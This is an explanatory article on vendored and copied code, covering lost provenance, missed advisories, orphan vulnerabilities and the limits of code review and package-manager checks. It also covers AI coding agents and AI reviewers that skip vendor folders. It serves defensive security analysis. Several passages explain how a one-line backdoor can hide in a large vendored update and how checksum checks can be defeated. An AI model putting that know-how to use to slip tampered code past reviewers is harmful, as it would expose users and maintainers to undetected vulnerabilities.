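# Vendored dependencies and opaque code copies: can software be audited when AI agents write it?

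## What is a vendored dependency, and what does a copy leave out?

Most software contains code that its own developers did not write. A programmer who needs to compress files, for example, will usually look for a library, which is code that somebody else has published for others to use. The project that produced the library is its upstream, and the library is a dependency of any program that relies on it. Developers commonly either declare the library by name and let a tool download it, or copy its files into their own repository, which holds the project's code and history. Programmers call the copying "vendoring", after the "vendor" folder where the copies often go, and a library kept this way is a vendored dependency.

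Vendoring used to be the ordinary way to make a program build the same way each time. *Lockfiles killed vendoring* (2026) attributes its decline to lockfiles, which record the exact version of each library a project uses, so the project no longer has to store the library itself. Ruby got lockfiles in 2010, and npm, the main JavaScript package service, got them in 2017. C has no central package service that everyone uses, so lockfiles never spread there in the same way, and C programmers still copy other people's files into their projects. Teams using other languages vendor too, often for good reasons such as building without a network connection. However, the copied code can arrive without the information that normally comes with it.

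### One library, two routes

Suppose a compression library called packlet consists of three source files and has just reached version 1.4.2. A team that runs a photo-sharing site wants to use it.

To declare a dependency, a developer adds one line to the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages the project uses. A package is a library or other piece of software bundled with a name, a version and other descriptive data. The line might read "packlet ^1.4.0", which in npm's notation accepts version 1.4.0 or any later release before 2.0.0. A program called a package manager reads the line and downloads a matching release, here packlet 1.4.2, from a package registry, a public service such as npm or Python's PyPI that holds released versions.

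The package manager then records what it chose in a second file, the lockfile. According to *Lockfile format design and tradeoffs* (2026), a typical entry holds the package's name, its exact version, the address it came from, an integrity hash and a list of the other packages it needs. An integrity hash is a fingerprint computed from the contents of the download, and changing a single character produces a different one. When a colleague installs the project later, the package manager fetches 1.4.2 again, recomputes the fingerprint and can refuse the download if the two differ. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the purpose is to make sure that teammates and deployments "install exactly the same dependencies". The hash shows only that the code hasn't changed, so a malicious release would pass the check as easily as a good one.

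Packlet also has its own manifest. Besides dependencies, a manifest can list the author, the licence and the source repository's address, as *What is a package manager* (2025) notes. A company can therefore find most of the licences that apply to its product automatically.

Six months later, a security researcher finds that a specially made file can make packlet write outside its own memory. Upstream fixes the flaw in version 1.4.3 and publishes an advisory, a notice that names the vulnerable package and the affected versions and usually carries a CVE number from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A dependency scanner can now find the vulnerable version by comparing the project's components with published advisories. (Vendors call this software composition analysis, or SCA.) GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, makes this comparison automatically. Its *Vulnerability detection*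 page explains that each new advisory triggers a scan of existing repositories and an alert for every affected one. The alert links to the affected file, describes the severity and gives the fixed version if there is one, according to GitHub's *About Dependabot alerts*. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, can also propose the change from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. The team reviews a few changed lines, runs its tests and accepts the update.

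The team may also ignore the warning about a declared package, though it has at least received one. Kula, Germán and colleagues reported in 2018 that 81.5% of the systems they examined still had old dependencies. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a reminder that declared packages are a burden too.

If the developer copies the code instead, they download the same three files, put them in a folder named "vendor/packlet" and save the result. The site behaves the same either way, but the manifest and the lockfile don't change. When the advisory comes out, a scanner that works from those two files finds no packlet and raises no alert, and Dependabot has no version number to increase.

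| Signal | Declared package | Copy with no record |
|---|---|---|
| Name | In the manifest and lockfile | At best, a folder name or a comment |
| Version | Exact version in the lockfile | Unknown unless somebody wrote it down |
| Integrity hash | Lockfile value to check at installation | No recorded value that ties the files to a release |
| Update notice | Alert and proposed update | None; somebody has to watch upstream by hand |
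| Licence record | A field in the package's own manifest | Only what came along in the copied files |

A copy's content can still help identify its source. Git, the system most projects use to track changes, computes a fingerprint called a blob hash from each file's exact content, so identical files have the same hash in every repository. An investigator with a large enough index of these hashes could match an untouched copy of packlet's main file in the photo site's repository to the upstream original. Once a developer changes even one line to silence a compiler warning, the file no longer matches any release of packlet, and a reviewer who wants to know whether the edit was harmless must first work out which release to compare it with. The copy is now opaque, meaning that nobody recorded its source, version or local changes, so nobody can readily check it against the original.

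He et al. sort the losses from copying code into four groups: provenance (where the code came from, which version it is, and who or what changed it), maintenance, security and licence compliance. Provenance comes first because the other three depend on it. For example, a team that does not know it has copied packlet 1.4.2 cannot tell whether an advisory about that version affects its code.

The Point Cloud Library, a project for processing 3D scans, carried a copy of part of zlib, a widely used compression library. He and colleagues report that a flaw with a 2016 CVE number stayed unpatched in that copy for nearly nine years. A flaw like this, which upstream has fixed but which survives in copies, is called an orphan vulnerability. In May 2025 the copy received its own CVE number, and INCIBE's entry, *CVE-2025-4638* (2025), rates the vulnerability as critical. Since version 1.14.0, the Point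 Cloud Library has by default used the zlib already installed on the computer. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, by Reid, Eng and colleagues (2021), counted 36,284 projects with an unrepaired copy of one file from LZ4, another compression library, although many of the vulnerable projects in the study looked like old, abandoned offshoots.

The right default is to assume, as *Lockfiles killed vendoring* says, that scanners can't see vendored code unless a team takes extra steps. For some package managers, however, GitHub's dependency graph can list libraries in a particular folder even if they have no manifest entry, according to Microsoft's *Manage your dependencies on GitHub*.

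### Vendoring with a record

Vendoring can still be a sound choice. Pip, the standard installer for Python packages, vendors more than a dozen libraries because there may be no installer present to fetch them. Its maintainers pin each library's version in a file called vendor.txt. When a library needs a security fix, they run a command that copies in the new release, and the change appears as a separate step in pip's history, as *Package manager library reuse* (2026) describes. Anyone can check a copy by downloading the release named in vendor.txt and comparing the two.

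According to the *Vendored Libraries* page for Dune, a build tool for the OCaml language, Dune's developers change a vendored library in its own repository or a public fork, then run a script to update the copy instead of editing it directly. Outsiders can therefore read a separate history of Dune's changes to each library.

Dfetch's *Vendoring*, the guide to a tool that fetches and tracks such copies, similarly recommends pinning an explicit version, documenting the source, keeping local changes as separate patches and retaining the licence. A reviewer can then rebuild the folder from upstream and inspect any differences, instead of reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar code with nothing to compare them to.

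Few projects keep such a record. In a sample of 690,500 copying events from public repositories, He and colleagues found a usable pointer to the source for only 10.5% of vendored libraries, and a checkable version for 2.3%. These are minimum figures, since their detector searched commit messages, review discussions and only part of the copied content. When they checked 50 copies of various kinds that the detector had marked as undocumented by hand, 12% had a recoverable pointer. If the same rate holds for vendored libraries marked as undocumented, roughly a fifth of all vendored libraries record where they came from.

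### Kinds of copy

A whole library in its own folder is the easiest copy to recognise, even when nobody has labelled it. A copy is harder to recognise when a developer takes only one or two files and puts them among the project's own. He et al. treat this as a separate category from vendoring and found no documented source for 97.8% of the copies in it.

A pasted snippet is smaller than a copied file. It may be a single function or a few lines inside a file that the developer otherwise wrote. Blob hashes can't detect it because they match only whole files. That is one reason why *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) calls its count of copied files a lower bound on copying. Pasting can still be a reasonable choice. FreeCAD, an open-source design program, suggests in its guidance for add-on developers that someone who needs only one or two functions should often copy just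 those, with attribution, rather than the whole package.

A fork is a copy of an entire project that other people develop separately. Some forks last for years, and their maintainers apply upstream's fixes by hand. FreeCAD tells developers to treat a modified fork as their own code rather than a dependency. This is a sensible rule about responsibility, but any part of the fork that nobody has changed still contains upstream's bugs, and upstream's advisories still apply to it.

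Before releasing a package, a publisher may bundle several libraries into one file and often minifies it, removing spacing and comments and shortening names so that the file loads faster. The package then has a name and a version in the registry, but the libraries inside it may have neither. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson found 6,292 npm packages that embed another package without declaring it, of which 207 carried vulnerabilities that npm's own audit command could not detect, as He and colleagues report.

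Static linking happens later, when a developer builds source code into a program. The build tools merge the library's machine code into the finished program. The source repository may declare the library, but a person who has only the program sees a single file. Gentoo's *Bundled dependencies*, a page in the Linux distribution's developer manual, warns that users of such a program probably will not know that it contains a vulnerable library.

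### Declared and copied supply chains

Researchers describe all this reuse as a software supply chain, by analogy with the suppliers behind a manufactured product. He and colleagues credit a distinction between two types of chain to Audris Mockus, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, and his 2019 keynote *Insights from Open Source Software Supply Chains*. A Type I chain consists of declared packages, with registries and lockfiles to show who depends on whom. A Type II chain consists of copied files, where the code moves but no manifest entry does. (Later work adds a third type, in which developers carry knowledge and habits from one project to another.)

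The two chains carry different risks. A team that declares packlet risks that upstream will neglect it or change it in a way that breaks the site. Copying removes the second risk, as Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) point out in *Cracks in The Stack*, but whoever copied the code then has to maintain it themselves. Most tools and research deal with declared packages. The two types can overlap. A Go project can declare its packages in a manifest and also keep copies of them in a vendor folder. The manifest makes those copies as easy to trace as any declared package.

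Companies and governments increasingly ask for a software bill of materials, or SBOM, to find out what a product contains. MITRE's *CWE-1395*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, quotes a definition of an SBOM as "a formal, machine-readable inventory of software components and dependencies". Some SBOM generators only convert lockfiles, so they omit any copied library that the lockfile doesn't list.

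A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. If the photo-sharing team asked one to add compression, the agent could declare packlet as a dependency, copy packlet's files, or write a new compressor that does only what the site needs. Writing new local code in place of a package is called regeneration.

Jahanshahi and Mockus propose treating model-written code as a fourth type of supply chain, which in their view resembles copying from the training data "in a way that obfuscates the origin". This is a framing of the problem, as their study measured flaws in training data, not in what models write. But it does point to a difference from older cases. Someone who finds a stray copy of packlet can, with enough effort, locate the original and its advisories. A compressor written by an agent may have no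 identifiable upstream, and no advisory will cover a flaw in it unless somebody discovers the flaw in that particular code.

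## How can an altered copy pass code review and automated checks?

A reviewer approving an update to a vendored library normally sees only what has changed since the last update. Comparing the copy with the upstream release would reveal tampering, but the reviewer isn't shown that comparison. Several checks built into package managers don't make it either, because they compare the copy with a record in the same repository.

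### One update, two comparisons

Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, each of which is a snapshot of the project's files. To show what a commit changed, Git lists the lines that differ from the previous commit. Programmers call this list a diff. On GitHub, a developer usually proposes a change by opening a pull request, a page where colleagues can read the diff and comment on it before the change joins the main version. The diff compares two snapshots from the project's own repository. Git doesn't compare them with upstream's code unless somebody fetches that code and asks for the comparison.

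Suppose the photo-sharing team has copied packlet 1.4.2 into "vendor/packlet". Upstream later releases version 2.0.0, a rewrite that splits the library into sixty files. A developer replaces the old folder with a new one and opens a pull request called "Update packlet to 2.0.0". The diff deletes 16,000 lines and adds 24,000, one of which is not in upstream's release.

On the pull request page, that line has a plus sign in front of it, like the other 23,999 added lines. The site's tests pass because the line makes no difference to ordinary files.

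The reviewer may not be able to see the line on the page. GitHub shows no more than 20,000 lines or 1 MB of raw data from a pull request's diff, according to its *Repository limits*, so at least half of the packlet update would be missing. Bitbucket stops at 8,000 changed lines per pull request and 2,000 per file, according to Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*. GitLab's default limit is 50,000 lines, but its administration guide, in the copy that Debian distributes, also gives a default limit of 200 KB, which 40,000 lines of code would almost certainly exceed. The reviewer can still download the change and read all of it.

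A more useful step would be to download the code that upstream tagged as version 2.0.0 (a tag is a label that marks the commit behind a release) and compare that folder with the team's copy. The whole result would be:

```diff
--- packlet-2.0.0/src/inflate.c
+++ vendor/packlet/src/inflate.c
@@ -811,6 +811,7 @@
 
 static int check_length(const header *h, size_t room)
 {
+    if (h->flags & 0x80) return PACKLET_OK;
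     if (h->length > room)
         return PACKLET_TOO_LONG;
     return PACKLET_OK;
```

This function checks that a block of data will fit into the memory set aside for it. The reviewer now has to consider only the extra line, instead of 40,000 lines, and that line skips the check whenever a particular bit is set in the file's header. Anyone who uploads a file with that bit set could make packlet write outside its own memory, a flaw much like the one upstream fixed in version 1.4.3.

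This comparison is easy only if the reviewer knows which release to download, and He and colleagues found that few copies record it. Without a record, a tool such as the one in Trail of Bits' *Detecting code copying at scale with Vendetect* can sometimes trace a copy to the commit it came from, even if somebody has renamed the variables. A comparison with upstream finds only changes made after the code left upstream. In the 2024 attack on xz, a compression tool, the attacker was one of the upstream maintainers, so a copy of the malicious release would have matched upstream exactly.

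### Honest patches look the same

Finding the extra line does not show whether it is malicious. Teams change vendored code for ordinary reasons, such as supporting an old compiler or applying a fix that upstream hasn't released yet. The line in packlet could be a hurried developer's workaround for an old camera that sets the bit and also writes the wrong length into its files, but an attacker might give the same explanation.

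Intentional departures from upstream seem to be common. He et al. studied commits that copied code and gave some indication of why. Among those that vendored a dependency, 70% pointed to developers bypassing upstream, while keeping the code available offline was a less common reason. Most commits give no reason, so this figure may not hold for vendoring in general. Still, a reviewer who compares a long-lived copy with its upstream release should expect some differences, possibly hundreds of lines, and a malicious line could be hidden among the legitimate changes.

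If the team has kept its local changes as separate patches, the reviewer can apply them to the upstream release and compare the result with the vendored copy. Any remaining difference is unexplained. The reviewer still has to judge the patches, but they are much shorter than the library.

### How people review very large changes

Google advises its engineers that 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). The packlet update is forty times the larger figure. The same paper cites dos Santos and Nunes (2017), who found that larger patches did worse on every measure of review effectiveness they considered. It also cites a survey respondent who could not do a good review of more than 50 lines. However, *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites evidence that reviewers did not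 reject changes solely because they were large.

The number of files in a change also affects how well reviewers check it. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a review comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file pull request has roughly half the odds of a comment that a file in a two-file one has. Bosu and colleagues (2015), cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that the share of useful comments also falls as a change touches more files.

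Reviewers tend to start at the top of the list of changed files and lose attention as they go down it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. GitHub sorts files alphabetically by path, so a folder called "vendor" usually comes after the project's own code in "src". An attacker who can choose which file to alter can pick one near the bottom of the list.

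The effect of this uneven attention on software quality is less clear. Rahman and colleagues checked whether each file was later involved in a bug fix, a rough sign that the review had missed something. The rate rose modestly, from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. Pull requests with around ten files did best, and very small ones did worse than expected. Files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, so many comments aren't good evidence that the code is safe.

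These results come from code changes in general. I would expect vendored updates to fare worse, for two reasons, but

 direct measurements would be needed to confirm it. A reviewer who believes that the code came straight from upstream has little reason to read it closely. They also probably don't know it well. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016), another study that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites, found a strong relationship between the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it and the number of defects that turned up after release. Nobody on the photo-sharing team wrote packlet.

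### Files that people can't usefully read

Even a patient reviewer would be unable to check some vendored files. A minified library may have thousands of statements on one line. Since a diff normally compares files line by line, changing one character marks the whole line as changed. In the 2018 event-stream attack on npm users, the attacker put malicious code in a minified file.

Generated code is code that a program has written from some other input, as when it builds a parser from a description of a file format. It may be readable, but it is often long and repetitive, so the sensible way to check it is to review the input, run the generator again and see whether the output matches the existing copy. For a binary file, such as a compiled program or a compressed archive, Git normally reports only that two versions differ.

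GitHub hides changes to generated files by default. A project can mark any path as "linguist-generated" in a settings file called .gitattributes. GitHub also treats some unmarked files as generated, and it uses a minified stylesheet as its example of how to reverse this. The reviewer sees the file's name and has to click to load the diff, as thoughtbot's *Automatically Collapse Generated Files in GitHub Diffs* explains.

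Hiding generated files lets reviewers concentrate on code that a colleague wrote, but it isn't a reliable security control. The .gitattributes file is an ordinary file in the repository, and GitHub's instructions don't require proof that a program generated the hidden files. Somebody who gets one short line into .gitattributes can make later changes to "vendor/packlet" collapse by default.

### What package managers check

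Automated checks can catch accidents, such as a half-finished update, and careless edits, such as a bug fix that a developer makes directly in the vendored files without telling anyone. An attacker with commit rights (permission to change the repository) is much harder to stop, because they can change the records as well as the code.

| Check | What it compares | Accident | Careless edit | Attacker with commit rights |
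|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go's vendor consistency check | The list of vendored modules with the manifest | Catches a list that is out of date | Misses changes inside files | Misses changes inside files |
| Cargo's file checksums | Each listed file with a hash stored beside it | Catches a damaged file | Catches it | Misses it if the attacker updates the hash |
| Yarn's `--check-cache` option | Stored packages with fresh downloads | Catches a damaged package | Catches it | Catches an altered package, unless the attacker disables the check |
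| npm's integrity hash, for a package with bundled libraries | The whole download with the lockfile | Catches a damaged download | Misses edits from before publication | Misses changes from before publication |

A Go project's vendor folder contains a file called modules.txt that lists each module (Go's term for a versioned package or group of packages) and its version. According to a comment in Go's source code, the consistency check compares this list with go.mod, the project's manifest. Since version 1.23, a build also fails if it needs a vendored package that modules.txt leaves out, as one of Go's own tests shows. But the check does not cover the contents of the source files, so it still passes if somebody adds the extra line to a Go version of packlet and leaves modules.txt unchanged.

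Go also has a command called "go mod verify", which checks the modules that Go has downloaded to the developer's computer but ignores the vendor folder. A request on Go's issue tracker to cover vendored code had been open for almost five years when one developer asked for a workaround. This is difficult partly because Go records a hash for each complete module, while the vendor folder leaves out files that the build doesn't need, so nobody can recompute the hash from that folder alone. Some large projects have written their own checks. Kubernetes has a script for verifying its vendor folder, and Moby, the project behind Docker, has one that recreates the folder and fails if any file has changed.

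Rust's package manager, Cargo, checks the contents of vendored files. When a developer vendors a package, Cargo creates .cargo-checksum.json beside it, with a SHA-256 hash of each source file. Before using the package, Cargo recomputes the hashes and stops if one doesn't match. The developer then sees an error message with a warning that vendored sources "are not intended to be edited" and a recommendation to use a separate, declared patch. A developer who changes a line and forgets about it will therefore find out quickly.

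An attacker can get around Rust's checksum check by changing a source file and its hash in the same commit. The check reads the expected hashes from the checksum file and doesn't contact the package registry. The checksum file can also hold a hash of the whole original package, but the check recomputes only the hashes of individual files. It also covers only the files listed there, so it would not examine an extra file that isn't listed. The list can even be empty, as leighmcculloch (2022) pointed out in *allow .cargo-checksum.json to be missing*, a request for an easier way to add packages by hand.

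This is consistent with Cargo's documentation. Rust's *Source Replacement* describes the hashes as protection against "accidental modifications", and Cargo is designed on the assumption that a vendored package is identical to the original. A successful Cargo build is not evidence that the two are identical.

Yarn, an alternative to npm for JavaScript, lets a team store its downloaded packages in Git so that the project works without an installation step. According to Yarn's *Cache strategies*, each package is one zip archive. The page favors committing these archives over the usual "node_modules" folder, partly because people tend to edit files in that folder by hand and commit the result. Archives make such edits less likely, but a reviewer can't read a zip file in a diff.

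Yarn's documentation acknowledges that this arrangement requires a team to trust the people who modify its repository. Otherwise, an outsider could alter the contents of a new dependency's archive before proposing the dependency. The "--check-cache" option guards against this by downloading every package again and comparing its checksum with both the lockfile and the stored archive. The check works even if someone changes the archive and the lockfile together, because the fresh download won't match either.

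However, a team has to turn the option on. Yarn automatically uses a "hardened mode" on pull requests in public GitHub repositories, but Yarn's *Security* lists only two protections in that mode. Both concern whether the information in the lockfile is accurate, and neither is re-downloading the archives. A team should also run the check from a configuration that the author of the pull request can't edit, since an attacker with broad commit rights could otherwise remove the check.

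An npm publisher can mark dependencies as bundled, and npm then packs their files into the publisher's own archive. When somebody installs the package, npm extracts those libraries from the archive instead of fetching them separately from the registry. npm describes a bundled library's version number in the older lockfile format as "purely for informational purposes".

If a publisher bundles packlet 2.0.0 with the extra line, the integrity hash for the publisher's archive will be correct, because npm computes it from the archive as published. A dishonest or compromised publisher can do this without access to the user's repository. Bundling may become more common, because npm version 12 ignores a file that publishers once used to pin the versions of their dependencies, and npm advises in its documentation that publishers who need pinned versions bundle their dependencies instead.

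### What AI reviewers leave out

An AI reviewer won't get bored by a 40,000-line update, but it can only help with files that it examines. GitHub's Copilot code review comments on pull requests automatically. According to GitHub's list of exclusions, it skips lockfiles and other dependency management files, as well as files in places where projects typically keep vendored or generated code. It would probably review the photo-sharing site's own code and skip "vendor/packlet".

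Teams can exclude more files. Organisations on GitHub's business plans can hide chosen files from Copilot, which then doesn't review them. In June, GitHub (2026) described path-based exclusions that a repository's administrators can set for code review. Confidentiality is one good reason to exclude files, but an altered file in an excluded path will get no automated review.

In a community thread called *Github Copilot code review doesn't review most files*, a user quotes a summary showing that Copilot had reviewed 5 of 15 changed files and generated no comments. A reader in a hurry could easily remember that there were no comments and forget that 10 files were not reviewed.

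Until recently, Copilot code review also did not cover very large pull requests. GitHub (2026) announced on 27 August that it now does, but this does not show how reliably the tool would find a single bad line in 40,000. The higher size limit also does not help with vendored files if the tool still excludes them by location.

The same announcement extended automatic reviews to pull requests that bots open, including GitHub's own coding agent. An AI review may be the only one on record for these changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review. Agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, so only about 16% of the total had a recorded review from a person. People may have reviewed more than that, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. If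 an agent updates packlet and the only reviewer is a tool that skips vendor folders, the extra line can reach the finished site without anyone having looked at it.

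## Do security fixes reach copied code?

An untampered copy of packlet can still become dangerous, because someone may find a flaw in packlet after the team has copied it. Many copies eventually get a fix, but often more than a year later, and the fix usually depends on a person noticing the problem.

### The path of a fix

When upstream releases a fix for a declared package such as packlet, an advisory and a scanner alert follow. The team then updates the package and releases a new version of its own software. If the team has an unrecorded copy instead, the scanner raises no alert, because the copy has no package name or version to compare with the advisory. A developer who hears about the flaw by chance still has to work out which version the team copied and whether its local changes conflict with the fix, then replace the files by hand.

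The team's own release matters most when its product is a library. Everyone who uses that library also has packlet's flaw and must wait for the team to release a fix. They may not know this, because packlet isn't listed in their own manifests.

### The same code under another name

A security advisory can miss even code installed through a package manager if that code is packaged under the wrong name. Java developers, for example, publish libraries on Maven Central, a registry that identifies each package by a group name, a package name and a version. Packages contain classes, the units that make up Java code, and a publisher can easily include classes from somebody else's library.

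CVE-2018-1270 is a flaw in Spring, a framework for Java applications. The upstream fix changed a single class, and spring-messaging is the only one of Spring's 58 packages that contains it. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (Plate, 2025) reports that OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, instead lists spring-core as the affected package. The Apache ServiceMix project also publishes its own package containing the same class. A scanner that relies on OSV's entry would therefore flag spring-core, which lacks the faulty class, and would have no basis for linking the ServiceMix package to the advisory.

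Plate, a security researcher at Endor Labs, also reports results from an earlier study he wrote with Andreas Dann and others. They took 254 vulnerable classes from 38 components and searched Maven Central for copies in other packages.

| Form of the copy | Vulnerable classes with such copies (of 254) | Packages | Package versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled again from source | 143 | 360 | 5,919 |
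| Merged with other libraries into one archive | 222 | 6,728 | 36,609 |
| Merged, without the original's identifying data | 222 | 3,882 | 24,500 |
| Moved to a different namespace | 17 | 89 | 168 |

Java developers use the term shading for moving a class to a new namespace, the prefix in the class's full name. Shading lets two versions of a library coexist in a program, but it also hides the class from a tool that searches for the original name. Dietrich, Rasheed and Jordan (2023) describe the result as a hidden dependency and propose a way to detect it from the code. Shading was the rarest form in the table, so most of these copies still had their original class names, and a scanner could have found them by looking inside the packages.

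Other languages have the same problem. In 2023 a serious flaw turned up in libwebp, a library for reading WebP images. Plate reports that 50 Python packages included a copy and that OSV's entry covered six of them.

Knowing a copy's version doesn't always help either, because maintainers often stop checking old releases and copies are often old. The 8.0 series of Tomcat, a Java web server, was no longer supported when upstream fixed CVE-2023-41080. The vulnerable function had not changed since version 5.5.23, but OSV's entry lists affected versions only from 8.5. A team that knew it had a copy of Tomcat 8.0 could look up that version and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

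Plate compared OSV with Endor Labs' database and found that they agreed on the affected Java packages for only 55% of vulnerabilities. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in showing that public data is incomplete. However, the individual examples are easy to check without trusting its database.

npm packages can hide copies in a similar way. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2022), in *What the Fork?*, looked for packages that duplicate another package without any link back to it. They scored the difference between packages P and Q as:

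d = I + 2(U_P + U_Q)

Here I is the number of files with the same name but different contents, and U_P and U_Q are the numbers of files whose names appear in only one package. A clone of packlet with a different manifest, two edited source files and one extra file scores 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The researchers counted a package as a clone if it scored 11 or less, with stricter limits for very small packages. In a manual check of 100 results, 94 were real clones.

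One of these clones copied version 3.9.1 of npm-registry-fetch, which could write passwords into log files. The original package fixed this in version 4.0.5. Neither of the clone's two updates included the fix, and npm's audit command could not link the advisory to the clone. Of the 207 clones with possible flaws of this kind, the researchers checked 20 and confirmed 18. Only eight of the 207 had enough downloads to suggest that real people were installing them, so the finding is better evidence that audits miss flaws in clones than that those flaws caused widespread harm.

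### How common copying is, and why people do it

The largest recent study of copied files, published by He and colleagues in July 2026, uses World of Code. This research collection covers nearly all public Git repositories and links each file version to every commit and project containing it.

The researchers used blob hashes to find about 2.2 billion file versions that appeared in more than one project, or 7.4% of all file versions in the collection. They then randomly sampled 0.1% of commits and kept those that added a file whose exact content already existed elsewhere. After merging near-duplicates and removing corrupt records, they had 690,500 copy events.

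An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the events into 13 forms. The table also shows how often the detector found a usable pointer to the source, and the median "snapshot lag", which is the time between when the newest copied file version was created and when it was copied.

| Form | Share of events | Source recorded | Median lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, styling and other interface files | 14.6% | 3.9% | 218 |
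| Configuration and infrastructure | 11.4% | 3.7% | 91 |
| Project templates | 8.4% | 6.2% | 229 |
| Fork maintenance and syncing with upstream | 8.1% | 10.3% | 7 |
| Course materials | 7.5% | 0.7% | 269 |
| Vendored dependencies | 7.0% | 10.5% | 107 |
| Individual algorithms and utilities | 4.0% | 2.2% | 141 |
| Data | 3.4% | 0.6% | 79 |
| Hardware and drivers | 2.2% | 21.9% | 155 |
| Moves between an owner's own projects | 2.1% | 3.7% | 3 |
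| Tests | 2.0% | 4.2% | 95 |
| Coincidental or generated matches | 28.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Unclear | 0.5% | n/a | n/a |

Overall, 4.3% of events had a recorded source, and the median lag was 155 days. Both figures include the coincidental matches, which the researchers regard as noise. Without those and the unclear cases, the share with a recorded source would still be only about 5.5%.

Of the vendored copies, 31.4% had a lag of more than a year. A long lag suggests that a copy was already out of date when it was added, but doesn't prove it. If the upstream project last changed a file three years ago and a team copies it today, the lag is three years even though the team has the latest version. The measure can also make old code look newer than it is, because reformatting a file creates a new version and the lag is then counted from that date.

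Copies linked to a pull request were much fresher, with a median lag of 2 days against 175 for the rest. This is weak evidence that opening a pull request makes code fresher, because projects that use pull requests are probably more active to begin with, and only 4.8% of copy events had one.

The researchers found only 3,912 events with a clear reason for the copying, and discarded 252 of those because they described ordinary changes. In the remaining 3,660:

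- 57% carried a change from one version of a project to another, such as a fix from the main Linux kernel to a manufacturer's fork.
- 23% bypassed upstream, for example because it was broken or slow to respond.
- 5% aimed at better performance or a smaller program.
- 5% separated parts of a project from one another.
- 3.5% kept code available offline or for reproducible builds.

The other reasons were awkward hardware, permanent and temporary workarounds, and teaching. The most common reason is a form of maintenance, and much of it spreads fixes, so a rule against copying would hinder that work. In contrast, most vendoring commits that gave a reason were bypassing upstream. A team that no longer relies on upstream for its releases has to remember to check there for fixes.

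### Copies with known flaws

To study security, He and colleagues built a separate dataset. They took the last version of each file before upstream projects changed it to fix one of 15,732 CVEs, then searched all of World of Code for commits that had copied any of these versions. Of the 17,314 commits they found, 88% were vendored dependencies, which account for only 7% of copying in general. Of the commits with a severity score, 80% scored at least 7 out of 10.

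The study doesn't estimate what share of copies is vulnerable. Dividing 17,314 by 690,500 wouldn't give that share, because the first number comes from a search of the full collection and the second from a sample of one commit in a thousand.

It also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use, because a project may copy a vulnerable file and never run the faulty function. PDFium, Google's software for displaying PDFs, includes a copy of LibTIFF, a library for reading TIFF images. PDFium's *Upgrade libtiff from 4.6.0 to 4.7.0* shows a record of CVEs that the team considered harmless because PDFium doesn't include the affected tools. Few projects leave such a note, so an outsider usually has to investigate.

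Exact matching also misses any file a developer edited before first saving it to the repository, so the true number of vulnerable copies is probably higher.

Relying on an AI model to assign the forms is a smaller worry. The model agreed with the human consensus on 82% of a test set of 257 commits, while two people working independently agreed with each other on 86%. They agreed most on vendoring. The model would have to make many errors in the same direction to overturn the 88% figure.

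### How many copies get repaired?

For vendored code, He and colleagues give two figures, 44% and 83%. Neither is a patch rate.

The lower figure counts a copy as repaired only if upstream's exact corrected file later appears in the project. Suppose the photo-sharing team types upstream's two corrected lines into its copy of packlet but keeps its own workaround for a compiler warning. The copy is now safe, but it isn't counted as repaired because its hash differs from that of upstream's corrected file.

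The higher figure counts a copy as repaired if anyone later changed the vulnerable file. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would change the file's hash, so the copy would count as repaired with the flaw still in place.

The actual rate is in between. The firmest conclusion is that 2,528 of the 15,163 vendored copies, or one in six, had no recorded change to the vulnerable file. For copies made while maintaining a fork, the range is 71% to 86%. The low end is probably higher than for vendored copies because people who sync a fork tend to copy whole files from upstream.

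The repairs that the researchers could observe were slow. The median delay between upstream's fix and the change in the copy was 640 days, and 677 days for vendored code. These figures exclude copies that nobody ever changed, so they understate how long a typical flaw survives. However, some of the changes may not have been fixes, and the delay is measured from upstream's fix even if the project copied the old file months later.

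Earlier studies found the same problem, but their numbers vary enormously. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, traced four flaws through World of Code in 2021. Two of them make a useful comparison:

| Status of projects that once had a vulnerable file | Heartbleed in OpenSSL (fixed in 2014) | CVE-2017-12652 in libpng (fixed in 2017) |
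|---|---|---|
| Still had a vulnerable version | 121 | 63,441 |
| Had a known fixed version | 3,156 | 458 |
| Had a changed file of unknown status | 211 | 20,274 |

OpenSSL encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and Heartbleed was front-page news. The flaw in libpng, a library for PNG images, was also officially rated critical, but few people outside the field heard about it. Publicity seems to have alerted projects with copied OpenSSL code to Heartbleed, much as a scanner alerts projects to flaws in their declared packages. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers knew which commit had introduced Heartbleed but treated every older version of the libpng file as potentially vulnerable. Many of the projects in both groups were also forks or abandoned.

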